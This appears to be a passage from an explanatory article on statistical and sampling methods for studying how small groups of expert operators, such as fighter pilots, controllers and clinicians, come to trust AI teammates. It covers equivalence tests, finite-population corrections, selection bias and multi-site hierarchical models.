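Lyons told Dolan that his team "found no evidence" of contamination between drones. Dolan's article makes the stronger claim that the experiment shows experienced pilots can tell reliable drones from unreliable ones. That may be true, but a small study can also miss a real effect.

If trust in the reliable drones fell by an average of 0.1 points, and the standard deviation of the 13 pilots' changes was 1 point, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 0.5. The result would not be statistically significant, but it would be compatible with a fall large enough to matter.

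An equivalence test addresses this by reversing the burden of proof. Regulators use the same idea to decide whether a generic drug acts enough like the original. Before the experiment, the researchers choose the smallest change they would care about, for example half a point. They can then claim that any effect is too small to matter only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between −0.5 and +0.5. (The interval is 90 percent because the method consists of two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level.)

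In the example, the interval for the 13 pilots runs from −0.59 to +0.39, so the result does not establish equivalence. With 52 pilots and the same average and standard deviation, the interval would run from −0.33 to +0.13, which would establish it. If the true effect were zero, about 36 pilots would give the test 80 percent power.

Choosing the half-point limit is the hard part. A researcher who wants to find no effect could choose a generous limit, so it would be better to ask the squadron beforehand how large a loss of trust would change the way pilots use their drones.

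### When only fifty people are qualified

Power calculations usually assume an unlimited population, but there may be only a few dozen people qualified to fly with a new system. If researchers study *n* people chosen at random from *N*, they can multiply the margin of error by

√((N − n) / (N − 1))

When a study includes 13 of 50 pilots, the finite population correction factor is 0.87. If about half of the 13 say they trust the system, the correction lowers the approximate margin of error from 27 percentage points to 24, a small gain from studying a quarter of the population. For 40 of the 50, it would lower the margin from 15 points to 7, and if all 50 took part there would be no sampling error.

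The method therefore works best when researchers can reach nearly everyone, which is realistic for a new aircraft. The Air Force has an experimental operations unit working out how to use collaborative combat aircraft before they enter service, according to a panel discussion published by AFA. A researcher could plausibly interview all the unit's pilots, and also its logistics and maintenance staff, whose work is changing too.

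But the correction applies only to questions about those 50 people. An air force usually wants to know how the next 500 pilots will react, and the first 50 were not chosen at random. Commanders probably chose some for their ability, and others may have volunteered because they like new technology. Even a survey of all 50 might therefore be a poor guide to how later pilots will react.

### Who takes part, and who decides

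How participants were selected is often a bigger problem than how few there are. Some of Lyons's 13 pilots, for example, had retired. They had the expertise but would never have to fly with the drones, which may have made them more relaxed about the drones' faults. Self-selection is also as much a problem in small expert studies as in surveys.

Participants who work together give researchers less information than their number suggests. Suppose a study includes six pilots from each of two squadrons, and the correlation between squadron mates' trust is 0.2. The 12 pilots are then worth only

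12 / (1 + 5 × 0.2) = 6

independent ones. Sharing stories about a machine could easily produce such a correlation. Recruiting two pilots from each of six squadrons would be more informative, though also more trouble to arrange.

Researchers often study test pilots in place of ordinary pilots, because test pilots use a system first. Judging by the Auto-GCAS studies, this works fairly well for finding out what matters to pilots, but less well for finding out how their trust develops.

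Rank and service culture can also affect the findings. A lieutenant may hesitate to criticise a system that a general has praised, particularly if the interviewer outranks them. Services also give people different amounts of choice. F-16 pilots could switch Auto-GCAS off, so leaving it on is some evidence that they trusted it, but Patriot crews had little time to choose. People may rely on a machine for quite different reasons when they have little freedom to refuse it.

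The organisations that control access to professionals often have an interest in the results. Researchers from the US Air Force and two of its contractors, Leidos and Booz Allen Hamilton, ran the experiment on the 13 fighter pilots. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* came mostly from the aircraft's developer, with one co-author from the Royal Canadian Air Force. These ties do not show that anyone distorted the findings, and the studies would probably not exist without these organisations. But a sponsor can choose which pilots take part and which results to publish, and readers cannot see what it left out. Registering each study before it begins would help, because outsiders would know if its results never appeared. For classified work, an independent office within the defence ministry could keep the register.

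Software updates can make even a well-run study out of date. If researchers take 18 months to publish and the developer updates the system every three months, the system will be six updates newer than the version studied by the time the paper appears. Time is one of the dimensions in Campbell's idea of similarity, and for AI teammates it may matter as much as differences between people.

### From pilots to controllers and clinicians

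Similarity between two professions is a weak reason on its own to apply a finding from one to the other. Pilots and surgeons may react differently to a false alarm, even though both are highly trained and can kill people by mistake. The argument is stronger if researchers can explain what caused the finding and show that the same cause is present in the other job. Polit and Beck call the first step *analytic generalisation*, going from particular cases to a broader theory.

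| Finding | Likely cause | Controllers | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary interventions damage pilots' trust | They interfere with the work | Should carry over to agents that give aircraft instructions | Should carry over to systems that slow people down |
| Operators learn where a tool is weak | Its errors follow a pattern and people soon find out about them | Already observed | Only where clinicians learn the right answer quickly |
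| Stories of rescues build trust | Everyone agrees on what would have happened otherwise | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| One faulty drone did not spoil trust in the others | Pilots knew which drone had failed | Untested | Untested |

The finding about unnecessary interventions seems the most likely to hold widely. Some of the radiologists Chupetlovska and colleagues interviewed objected to interference with their work, much as fighter pilots do. The Army drone operators, whose trust hardly depended on the number of false alarms, may only appear to be an exception, since those alarms gave them little extra work.

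How easily operators learn a tool's weak points depends on how soon they find out whether its advice was right, which varies by job. An air traffic controller can often see within minutes whether two aircraft were converging, but a radiologist may not learn for months whether a shadow was a tumour, and may never find out if the patient moves away. Clinicians would therefore need another source of feedback, such as regular reports comparing the AI's past advice with later diagnoses, before researchers could expect them to judge it as precisely.

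Rescue stories are harder to transfer to other operators. When an AI points out a tumour or a conflict between aircraft, the doctor or controller can usually say they would have noticed it themselves, which nobody could say of an unconscious pilot. A story about such a case might still persuade colleagues, but it would be weaker evidence.

The idea that operators see themselves as parents of the machine probably applies only where they expect to help train it, and few clinicians expect to. Absolute trust ratings, such as an average of 3.8 out of 5, should not transfer at all, because they depend on the system, the scale and the task.

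The study by Guest and colleagues suggests a way to test some of these claims. They built most of their list of codes from interviews in Ghana, then found that it needed little change for interviews in Nigeria. The codes also appeared with similar frequency in the two countries. Researchers could ask pilots and controllers the same questions and count how many new codes the controllers' answers required. But a coder with a finished list tends to fit new remarks into it, so it would be safer for one team to code the controllers' interviews without seeing the pilots' codes, and for another to compare the two lists.

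### Better ways to use scarce experts

The most useful change would be for several research teams to run the same study under a shared protocol, with the same trust questions, scripted failures and definition of reliance. Four squadrons of 13 pilots would provide the 52 people that Brysbaert recommends. The combined study would have less statistical power if the effect differed between squadrons, but the researchers would then learn that it did. Polit and Beck argue that successful replications are more convincing when the people and settings vary, so squadrons from different air forces would be better than four at one base.

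If a shared protocol has a poor main questionnaire, every team will repeat the same mistake, and some commonly used scales have serious faults. A failure that seems realistic to fighter pilots might also mean little to drone operators. Teams could address these problems by keeping a common core and adding a few questions or tasks of their own.

Researchers could then combine the results in a hierarchical model, which estimates both the average effect and how much it varies between sites. Suppose trust falls by 0.3 points on average, and the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.2 between squadrons. One squadron reports a fall of 0.8, with a standard error of 0.3. The model gives that squadron's own result a weight of

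0.2² / (0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.31

and estimates its true fall as 0.3 + 0.31 × (0.8 − 0.3) ≈ 0.45 points. The extreme result counts for something, but the model treats much of it as chance.

The model also predicts the effect in squadrons that nobody has studied. If the average and the variation were known exactly, about 95 percent of squadrons would have a true effect between a rise of 0.1 and a fall of 0.7. This range comes closest to showing whether the findings hold for other operators. But four or five sites are too few to estimate the variation well, and no model can make the squadrons that agreed to take part representative of those that refused.

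Comparing matched groups of experts and novices would show when students are an acceptable substitute. Both groups should do the same task with the same failures, and researchers should match them on age where they can, since experienced pilots are usually older. The groups don't need to be the same size, and students cost little to recruit, so researchers can easily improve an experiment by adding more of them. With 14 pilots and 14 students, an experiment can reliably detect only a difference of at least 1.1 standard deviations, but with 100 students it can detect one of about 0.8. If the groups were equivalent on some tasks, researchers could use students for those and save the pilots for the rest.

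Fuller reporting would be the easiest improvement. Polit and Beck examined more than 1,000 articles in leading nursing journals and found that nearly a fifth did not give the participants' sex and nearly half did not give their average age. Interview studies left out such details more often than quantitative ones, although applying their findings elsewhere depends more on readers being able to compare settings. Studies of AI teammates should also state how many people declined to take part, how many units the participants came from, whether participants were free to switch the system off, which version of the software they used and how often it was wrong.

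Armed forces will not publish all of this, because a table of a drone's errors would be useful to an enemy. When there are only a few qualified pilots, details such as age and flying hours could also identify individuals. Researchers could publish ranges instead of exact figures and give the full details to reviewers with security clearance, who could then say publicly which other units the findings are likely to apply to.
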